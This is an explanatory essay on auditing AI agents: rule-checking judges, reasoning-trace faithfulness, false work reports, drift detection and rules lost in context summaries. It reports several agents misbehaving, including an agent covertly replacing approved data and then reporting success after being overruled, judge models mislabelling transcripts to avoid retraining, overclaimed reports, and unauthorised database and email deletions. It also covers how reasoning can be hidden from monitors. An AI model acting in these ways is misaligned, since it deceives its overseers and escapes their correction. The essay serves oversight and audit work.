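Sharma and colleagues had human annotators review 15 verdicts on message rules. The annotators found no false alarms among the 13 verdicts that reported violations. That is encouraging, but a judge that was wrong about one flag in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting 13 in a row right. They also checked how well the rules had been extracted from the agent's instructions. Of ten sampled rules, nine matched the instructions fully and one left out a condition. Of ten sampled passages from the instructions, the extracted rules covered nine.

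A lost condition can matter, because the entire dispute about the invoice depends on whether the limit applies "per payment" or "per invoice". An error in an extracted rule also affects every trace that the judge checks against it. A hundred or so rules, as in the airline case, are few enough for the workflow's owner to read once, which seems a better use of their time than reading traces.

Cao and colleagues checked more verdicts, and confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled assessments (89.3%) by hand. For errors involving unnecessary or forbidden actions, they used a program to compare the agent's actions with those the task required, which supported about 90% of the judge's findings. They also read all 131 airline runs the judge had classed as corrupt successes, and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Several false alarms came from the simulation or from wording,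 such as when the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims.

These figures are good, but they mostly measure how often a reported violation is real. They do not establish how many violations the judge missed. Measuring that would require people to read a sample of runs that the judge had passed, and only two of the verdicts in Sharma and colleagues' sample were passes.

The missing figure matters most for GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the agents under test, and which scored best on most of the checks. Those scores may be accurate, but a model that misapplies a rule as an agent may misapply it in the same way as a judge, and reading the flagged runs would not reveal this. Using a judge from another company would have been a simple safeguard.

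High accuracy in these tests may not carry over to a company where violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of proper runs. If half of 1,000 runs contain a violation, it will flag 450 runs correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 95% of its flags will be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs contain a violation, it will flag 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about 15% will be right. The benchmark runs were much closer to the first case, while a well-run accounts department should be closer to the second.

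Sharma and colleagues also did not measure how much AgentPex's scores would change if the check were repeated. Its judge scored each trace once, at a setting that makes a model's output partly random. An auditor whose verdict could cost a supplier or an employee money ought to know how much the scores vary. Repeating the check is cheap, since one pass over a trace cost about two cents and took a little over two minutes.

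All the human comparisons come from the teams that built the tools, and other evidence also suggests caution. Sharma and colleagues cite TRAIL, a 2025 collection of traces with errors marked by people, as a sign that models still had difficulty debugging traces. In the experiment with altered records described earlier, the model that caught more alterations also raised far more false alarms. That was a different task, but it suggests that the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of rules.

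A model judge can't always tell from the conversation whether a task succeeded. Sharma and colleagues used the scores for message rules to predict which runs the benchmark had marked as failed. Given one failed run and one successful run, the failed run had the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors appear only in the database, not in the trace, so an auditor who uses a model judge still needs outside records such as the bank's.

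Much of this uncertainty is avoidable, because many rules can be checked without a language model. Sharma and colleagues recommend using a program to check structural rules. For the invoice, these would include the payment limit and the order of approval and payment. A language model is more useful for judging whether an email to a supplier misrepresented the company's policy.

### Intent that nobody wrote down

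Both methods can miss an agent that satisfies the whole specification but still defeats the workflow's purpose. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover experts' unwritten norms. Where a company has no formal policy, they use the agent's instructions as the standard, but those may have the same gaps. If the finance director never explained that the limit exists to get large bills reviewed, neither a replay program nor a judge restricted to explicit rules has a stated purpose to compare the split payment with.

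Cao and colleagues suggest learning unwritten norms from experts' demonstrations or stated preferences. That could work for common situations but is less promising for the split invoice, because a company may have few past cases in which an employee considered splitting one and decided against it.

People often find it hard to state everything they want from a workflow, so it may be easier to ask them about particular runs. A finance director can look at "read, match, pay, pay" and say whether it should pass. If the director says no because nobody reviewed the bill, only the two process models that apply the limit to the invoice total remain. Asking about a large invoice that someone approved and the agent then paid in two instalments would show which of those two the director wants. A company could do this with a few dozen real or invented runs before it gives the workflow to an agent.

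Such questions improve the specification for the next audit, but they are a weaker basis for judging the run that prompted them. If the rule written at the time applied to each payment, the agent complied with it, and a finding of "violation" would hold the agent's developer to a rule that did not yet exist.

### Harmless detours

The opposite objection is that these methods flag too much. Of the 723 violations AgentPex counted for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 449 were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This broke an explicit rule, but it often made no difference to the customer. In the airline case, the four remarks about style lowered the score for message rules to 85. Because that score is critical, the overall score was also 85.

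Other cases are less clear. The instructions told the agents to use a calculator tool, but Claude sometimes did the sums itself. In Sharma and colleagues' example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. They ask whether this is a fault or a sensible shortcut, and point out that instructions rarely distinguish what an agent must do from what it should do. An auditor has some reason to favour the rule, because a correct sum in one run is weak evidence about the next, and a calculator call leaves a record to check.

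Alignments have the same weakness. If the accounts agent read the invoice twice because it was hard to make out the first time, aligning the log with a strict process model would produce one log move, which counts as much as a missing approval. Petković and colleagues' replay program would accept the second reading, because it allows any number of actions within a task that is under way. But it could also miss unauthorised reading for that reason, so they recommend a separate check of permissions for each access.

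False or trivial alarms take time to read, and Sharma and colleagues warn that people will stop paying attention if a tool reports every lapse in style alongside serious security failures. A single mistake can also appear several times, because the extraction may put one instruction under two headings, leading two evaluators to penalise the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues suggest grouping related violations and ranking them by severity.

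That ranking is part of the workflow's intent, so it should come from the people responsible for the workflow. For supplier payments, they might decide that a missing approval or a payment without a matching order always goes to a person, while a repeated reading of an invoice only appears in a monthly count. They should settle the ranking before the audit, because an auditor who set the weight of each deviation after seeing the split payment could make the same run score 0.88 or 0.41.

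## Do an agent's stated reasons settle what it was trying to do?

If neither the actions nor the written rules explain why the accounts agent split the payment, an auditor may look for reasons that the agent itself gave. A log can contain three kinds:

- a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do (often called its chain of thought), such as "The approver is away, but two smaller payments would each be under the limit"
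- a justification, a short note that comes with a tool call, such as "instalments allowed by terms"
- an explanation, which the agent gives afterwards in its closing report or when someone asks

The model writes the first two before the payment is made, so they can influence it. It writes the explanation later, perhaps without access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written for GPT-5.5, describes conversations in which messages carry over from one step to the next but the reasoning does not. An agent asked the next morning why it split a payment may be inferring its reasons from the record, as an auditor would.

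### Which reasons can a company read?

Reasoning traces are the hardest to obtain. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, customers never receive the raw text through ordinary settings, but they can request a summary written by a different model. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default, so a company that never changed the setting has an empty field in its log. The reply includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, but the customer can't read it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies a summary only on request.

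There are exceptions. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers older Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, tells customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. A company can also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and keep everything the model writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to do this with OpenAI's own open-weight model.

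Justifications are easier to collect. Some Claude and GPT models write short progress messages before tool calls, and a company can add a required "reason" field to its payment tool. The field should ask for a business reason, because Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse to describe their internal reasoning in a reply.

Many existing logs contain little reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Only 670 (11.5%) contained any reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters, or about seven words.

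### Do reasoning traces mention what changed the answer?

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the output. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment and repeats it on other models. It works like this:

1. The researchers give a model a multiple-choice question.
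2. They ask it again with a hint planted in the prompt. The hint may be a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern or a piece of metadata, for example.
3. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, since the hint must have had an influence there.
4. They check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a longer trace is more candid. Chen and colleagues also found that models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

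Young tested 12 newer open-weight models on 498 questions, and acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

What an auditor can learn also depends on which text they have. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, another 2026 analysis of 12 open-weight models, covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. It reports that the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in another 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases. A justification sent with a tool call may be more like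 an answer than a reasoning trace, but neither experiment tested tool calls or the reasoning summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. A second model writes those summaries and leaves out material beyond what the first model already omitted.

Tests that use multiple-choice hints may also make reasoning traces look less faithful than they would in an agent's log. A model can follow a hint without thinking about it, whereas the accounts agent had to compare an invoice total, a limit and a due date. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task. But it also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

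An experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), supports the same conclusion. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions were as accurate as those of a second model that had read the entire reasoning trace.

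### Do traces help a reader recognise misbehaviour?

A trace can be useful to an auditor even if it leaves out much of what drove the model's behavior, as long as it looks different when the agent is misbehaving.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only a model's actions detected much less than monitors that saw its reasoning. But the models were unusual in that they pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and the "action" was mostly a written answer. In some examples, the reasoning made a link to a planted cue explicit, but the answer left the link out. Tool calls contain different evidence than written answers do, so the gap could be larger or smaller for an agent that, for example, pays bills.

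A simulated case shows what a trace can add to an agent's stated reasons. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested models for harmful behaviour in invented workplaces. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to an experiment that would remove certain internal representations from a model during training. After the project lead overruled it, the agent secretly replaced the approved data with zeros, so the experiment changed nothing, and then reported that the run had completed successfully.

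In its reasoning before the report, Gemini considered whether to mention the zeros and decided not to. That makes it very hard to believe the omission was an honest oversight. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, compared with one of 220 runs across the other 11 models. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these figures don't estimate how often covert interference happens in real use. The researchers also treat the reasoning with caution, and they quote only a summary of it.

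A trace is much harder to interpret when it doesn't mention a suspected purpose. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors about a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself, and its reasoning never mentioned concealing fraud. In a separate run of that scenario, the model recognised that the figures were misleading and refused. In the first run, it may have failed to notice this, or noticed but not written it down.

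An agent can also express doubt early in a trace and appear sincere by the end. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that negotiate tasks on behalf of employees who have confidential reasons for their preferences. Of 20 agents that made a false claim after acknowledging the problem in their reasoning, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the claim. Twelve of them ended up treating the claim as true. An auditor who read only the last lines of those traces could mistake the false claims for honest errors.

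### False accounts of finished work

Agents' closing reports are often wrong about the work itself, which is easier to check than a motive. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. In a separate collection of such claims, where the agent had admitted the error after a user challenged it, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

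In most of the examples, an agent did real work but drew an unjustified conclusion. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the previous version. Another added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on up to five tasks that required reviewing a set of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects they were tested on, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

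The tasks were designed to be long and demanding, so the rates may be lower for routine work such as paying invoices. The method still suits an audit well, because Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the record of tool calls and don't need to know whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

An agent's closing report may also describe what it planned to do rather than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of steps in each agent's plan, log and final report. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). If the accounts agent had planned to get approval and make one payment, its report might describe those steps even after it had split the bill. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the model may simply use its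 plan as a template for the summary, and they don't treat the resemblance as evidence of intent.

Their best-known figure, that agents mentioned only about one action in eleven, deserves less weight. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, each matched to at most one action, so even a perfectly honest four-claim report could have covered only 7% of the log. The false claims are more worrying, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had never run the tests.

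### What agents say when someone asks

In July 2025, during a freeze on changes, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had "panicked". The agent had also made up data during the project, and Lemkin considered the apology email it wrote at his request partly untrue.

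The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it anyway. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Which of these is true matters for judging the agent, but the false statement was dangerous either way, because a more trusting user might have given up on the data.

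These two statements are very different as evidence. Lemkin could test the claim about recovery by attempting one, but no entry in an execution log could confirm that the agent "panicked". People use that word to explain human mistakes, and it may just be what a language model produces when an upset person demands to know why it did something terrible.

Direct questions can still be useful. In the simulated experiment, the project lead asked Gemini whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini then admitted that the data had been zeros, and later that it had hidden this on purpose. An auditor could check the first admission against the files and the second against the earlier reasoning. In a variant of the scenario, the agent described confession in its reasoning as a way to trigger an investigation that would stop the project. An agent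 may therefore confess truthfully but leave out some of its reasons for confessing.

Agents may also concede too much. Yang and colleagues took 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, compared them with the records, and couldn't settle 56 of them. An auditor shouldn't treat "You're right, I did that to avoid review" as proof either, particularly if the question suggested the answer.

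### Evidence or testimony?

Researchers disagree about how far auditors can rely on reasoning traces. Baker and colleagues, in Young's summary of their work, argue that a trace can be highly informative even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation, provided it correlates with the behaviour that matters. On this view, stated reasons are the best evidence of purpose that an auditor is likely to get. Others consider them unreliable. They can cite the planted hints, and work by Roger and Greenblatt which found that models can encode reasoning in text whose surface meaning doesn't reveal it.

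The first view seems right about traces that contain an admission, and the second about traces that don't. Suppose, as before, that there is a 5% chance the accounts agent was avoiding review. Suppose also that an agent with that purpose mentions it in 25% of traces, roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used, while an agent that only wants to pay on time writes something similar in 1%.

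| What the trace contains | Chance that the agent was avoiding review |
|---|---|
| A mention of avoiding review | 57% |
| No mention, if guilty agents mention it 25% of the time | 3.8% |
| No mention, if guilty agents mention it 90% of the time | 0.5% |

With the lower rate, an admission changes the auditor's opinion a great deal, and a trace with no admission barely changes it. The rates come from tests with multiple-choice questions, and nobody has measured them for split payments. They can also vary widely with the subject, as in an experiment Young cites where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

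Even a faithful trace may not settle what the agent was trying to do. An agent could write "Two smaller payments would each be under the limit" while checking that it had permission or while looking for a way around the approver, and the sentence would be accurate in either case.

### When can an auditor corroborate a reason?

An auditor can check a stated reason to the extent that it refers to something outside the agent's own text. For the note "instalments allowed by terms", for example, the auditor can read the contract. If the contract doesn't allow instalments, the note is false. If it does, the auditor can check whether the agent opened the contract or the invoice terms before it paid, or just guessed correctly.

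| Stated reason | What to check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Instalments allowed by terms" | The contract, and whether the agent read the terms first | Whether the clause was why it split the payment |
| "Approver unavailable" | The staff calendar and the list of deputies | Whether it would have asked an available approver |
| "Due today" | The invoice | Whether it also wanted to avoid review |
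| "I did not mean to bypass the limit" | Nothing directly | Nearly everything |

A true reason may still be a poor justification, because the supplier's terms don't settle what the finance director wanted.

To find out whether the clause influenced the agent, the company could run the task many times with and without the clause in a test copy of the workflow. If the agent splits the bill just as often without the clause, the note probably didn't give the real reason. If it stops splitting the bill, the clause mattered, but the agent may still have been trying to avoid review, since that might also require the supplier to accept two payments. To test for this, the company would also have to vary whether an approver is available.

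Lynch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, asking Claude models to label transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told the judges that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. In some traces, the Claude judges gave that consequence as their reason. When the researchers reversed the consequence and left the transcripts unchanged, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 16.7%. This is far better evidence of a motive than the traces alone would have been.

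Companies can make such checks easier by requiring the agent to give a reason that cites a document and a clause, and by logging that reason before the payment goes through. If the log is tamper-evident and the company has anchored it, nobody can improve the reason after a complaint without the change being detectable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest that each outcome claimed in a closing report should link to the action that verified it. "Paid in full" would link to the bank's confirmation, and a claim with no such link would be marked as unverified.

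## What does drift detection show, and what does it miss?

Some problems are hard to see in a single run. If the accounts agent splits one large invoice, the due date may explain it. If it splits a few more every month, something has changed, and an auditor has to compare many runs to notice. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over time. An auditor can measure it against a baseline, meaning the agent's own behaviour in an earlier period, or against the goal that people set for it. The two can give different answers:

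| | Behaviour matches the baseline | Behaviour has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the workflow's intent | The agent pays whole invoices, as before | Suppliers start sending smaller invoices, and the agent pays them |
| Defeats the workflow's intent | The agent has split large invoices since its first day | The agent starts splitting large invoices |

A detector that compares an agent with its own past can tell the columns of this table apart, but not the rows.

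### How a detector works

A typical detector takes four steps:

1. Choose features of the log, such as the share of payments just under a limit or the order of tool calls.
2. Fix a reference window, a period whose behaviour counts as normal.
3. Compute a distance between the reference window and the latest window.
4. Set a threshold for the distance, above which the detector raises an alarm.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the alarm as the first time the statistic crosses a threshold chosen to control false alarms under reference conditions.

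For the accounts agent, the feature could be payments between 9,000 and 10,000 euros. Suppose the reference window of 500 payments contains 20 of them (4%) and the latest window of 500 contains 60 (12%). A standard test for comparing two shares divides the difference by its expected random variation:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *p* is the share in both windows together, 80 out of 1,000. The result is 0.08 / 0.0172, or about 4.7. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would turn up about three times in a million comparisons.

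A common threshold for z is 3, which gives a false alarm in about 0.27% of comparisons. A company that checked 12 features every week would make 624 comparisons a year and could expect one or two false alarms. The formula assumes that payments are independent, but a split invoice produces two at once. If every payment in this range were half of a split invoice, z would be closer to 3.3, which is still above the threshold.

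The alarm is statistically clear, but it doesn't identify a cause. Suppliers may have started sending smaller invoices. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists other innocent causes, including new kinds of request, different users, changes in the data an agent retrieves, and model updates. An auditor can narrow these down by matching payments to invoices, but only if the log contains invoice numbers. If the 40 extra payments settle 40 separate invoices, the suppliers' invoicing probably changed. If they settle 20 invoices of about 19,600 euros each, the agent is splitting bills.

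The detector would not flag the single disputed run, because two more payments would raise the count only from 20 to 22, for a z of about 0.3. It would also miss an agent that had split invoices since its first day, because both windows would contain about 60 such payments and z would be about zero.

One way to catch that agent is to track a feature whose normal value comes from what the workflow is meant to do rather than from its past runs. For example, the number of invoices above 10,000 euros that the agent paid without approval should be zero in every window, including the first. But this is rule checking applied to many runs, and someone must first decide that the limit applies to the whole invoice. A company could also ask the finance director to review the reference window before relying on it.

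### What counts as normal?

Whether a detector raises an alarm can depend on its reference window. Suppose the number of payments just under the limit rises by five per window, from 20 to 60. A detector that compares each window with the previous one never gets a z-score above 0.8, so it raises no alarm. A detector that always compares against the first window raises an alarm when the count reaches 45.

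A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents that learned new facts from each other. A detector with a fixed reference kept raising alarms about this legitimate learning. A detector with a moving reference adapted to the learning, but largely missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

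Drift results depend just as much on how the alarm threshold is calibrated. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor measured three approved agents at 70% to 83% of the threshold. Under a different calibration, the same agents measured above 120%, and the monitor flagged them. With the first calibration, which worked better, it cleared all ten approved agents and caught all seven drifting ones, but the researchers had injected the drift themselves. An auditor who receives a drift report should therefore ask how the company set the threshold and whether it did so before seeing the result.

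Detectors can also measure the wrong features. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested five standard detectors on 100-turn conversations in which models had to keep track of quantities such as budgets and stock. When the models worked from the full history, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even though the questions were no harder. Measures that didn't require the right answers barely showed this decline. The replies remained fairly consistent and coherent, and repeated replies to the same question became more alike.

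None of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across the three models, which were older and mostly small. This was partly because the detectors in the main setting averaged over 20 turns, so the first average was ready only when most of the collapse had already happened. An accounts agent that went wrong in its first week would be similarly hard to detect, because the baseline would include the faulty week.

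### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, arguments |
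| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, interventions by people |

To calculate the index, software multiplies each group's average by its weight and adds the results. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The software computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if the index is below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

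Combining so many measures can hide a serious change in one of them. If an agent's tool use changed completely while all other scores stayed perfect, the index would be 0.75, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm. The split payments would affect only some of the tool-use measures. If the score for the order of calls fell to 0.4 and the score for arguments to 0.6, the index would still be 0.92. An auditor with a particular concern would do better to look at the separate measures.

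The baseline is also short. If 4% of payments are just under the limit, a baseline of 20 payments would contain about one of them, too few to detect a moderate increase.

The 847 workflows in Rath's paper are all simulated, so the "drift" in them depends on how Rath modelled the agents. Drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, using a cut-off of 0.85 instead of the 0.75 that triggers an alarm. This figure is not evidence about when real agents start to drift, so it gives a company no reason to schedule its first review for interaction 73. The index is a list of things worth measuring, with weights that nobody has yet tested on deployed agents.

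### Do real models depart from their goals?

To measure drift from a goal, researchers need to know which actions serve it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation that makes those actions clear. A language model manages an investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and each stock suits one goal or the other. The model then receives emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch.

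The drift score compares an agent's run under pressure with a baseline run in which it pursues its stated goal undisturbed. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Because the agent pursues the stated goal in the baseline run, the score measures departure from that goal and not just change.

Arike and colleagues tested four models released in 2024, and all of them drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, where the agent had to pursue another goal temporarily and then switch back. Agents drifted more by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by buying them. A log has no entry for something the agent didn't do, so an auditor will miss the omission unless someone knows that the sale, or the request for approval, should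 have been there.

The researchers suspected that agents were imitating the pattern of their own earlier actions. When those actions were replaced with meaningless text of the same length, the agents usually drifted much less. When the researchers replaced only the agent's replies with random sentences and kept the other messages, drift increased with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

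Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these kept to their goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted, and had the newer models continue it for ten steps. Several of them adopted the drift:

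- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal.
- The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it.
- GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

In a longer test that also involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

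The effect depended on the task and the instructions. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order, most models recovered from the inherited drift. Some apparent drift in the stock simulation came from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. None of these is a frontier model now, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

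The basic risk still applies when a company replaces the model behind its accounts agent halfway through a job, or lets one agent take over from another. If the inherited history includes a series of split invoices, the new model may keep splitting them. Testing the new model on fresh tasks would not reveal this problem.

An agent can also exceed its authority while still pursuing its task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 600 runs in which agents did this during multi-step tasks. Three language models acting as judges classified about 97% of the first violations as advancing the task. The figure is rough because the judges barely agreed on why the violations happened and no people checked their labels. But it is consistent with the split payment, which also completed the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that goal drift is hard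 to detect in real time because it develops through actions that each look plausible.

### When a summary drops the rule

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. The agent's software may have dropped the rule during compaction, when it replaced a long history with a summary.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until instructed. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that the inbox's size triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Compaction could explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after those commands.

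In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and a different model. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

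Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, studied the problem in seven models. Each test with compaction had the same steps:

1. The conversation begins with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above 100 dollars.
2. The agent does unrelated work until the history is long.
3. The software replaces the history with a short summary.
4. The agent receives a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule, and a program checks whether its tool call does so.

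Chen ran 1,323 episodes, including comparisons in which the agent could still see the full history or had never received the rule. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging by model from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, Chen also had a language model check whether the rule was still in the shortened history. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained.

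Those figures alone don't rule out that long or difficult conversations cause both the lost rules and the bad decisions, but two further tests make this less likely. GLM-5.1 followed the rule when given a long history in full. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary that left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

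Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as protecting customers' social security numbers, by only 6. Models have already learned to refuse many requests that violate general norms, but a company's payment limit is available to them only if it is in the prompt. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which probably raised the violation rates. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

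Chen tested "pinning" the rule, which means the software stores it separately from the conversation and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% in all seven models, and each insertion added about 47 tokens. In a separate test on three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a program that extracts users' constraints and stores them apart from the summary. It retained over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

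Pinning needs a rule that someone can quote. Chen also found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. The accounts agent's 10,000-euro limit may well be in such a message, but a remark the finance director made during the run, such as "let me see anything unusual", probably isn't.

### Do better models write better summaries?

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is left out usually stays lost. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7, although both had instructions from the software to keep the user's constraints.

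Real conversations showed a similar pattern. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, summaries dropped 19% of the constraints users stated. They dropped 6% of requirements for what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the build requirements from the files it has already written, while the other instructions may exist only in the conversation.

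An ordinary performance monitor may miss this loss. More frequent compaction had no measurable effect on task scores for two of the models. An accounts agent could likewise keep paying every invoice on time after losing the instruction to get large ones approved.

### What the model had in front of it

An auditor therefore needs to know what the model could see at each step, as well as what it did. Suppose the accounts agent splits an invoice at step 200. The tool calls would be the same whether or not its prompt still contained the approval rule. If the rule was still there, the agent went ahead despite it. If a summary at step 150 had dropped the rule, the agent may have had no way to know about it, and the software that produced the summary needs attention.

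A summary can also contain a permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small open-weight models on new tasks and studied the summaries that the agents wrote for themselves. Depending on the model, 0.1% to 1.3% of the summaries stated an unsupported permission, and 1.2% to 2.4% stated an unsupported restriction. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval. The agent's summary recorded the change as approved with a condition, and the agent made the change in two of four reruns. The rates are low, but an agent that summarizes its history many times has many chances to make such a mistake.

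If a log saves space by storing each message only once, it must also include every summary, the time it took effect and the messages it replaced, so that an auditor can rebuild the prompt for any step. This doesn't work if the company can't read the summary, as with the encrypted items that Codex uses. Pinning helps here too, because an auditor can still see the pinned rule in every logged request even if the rest of the history is unreadable.

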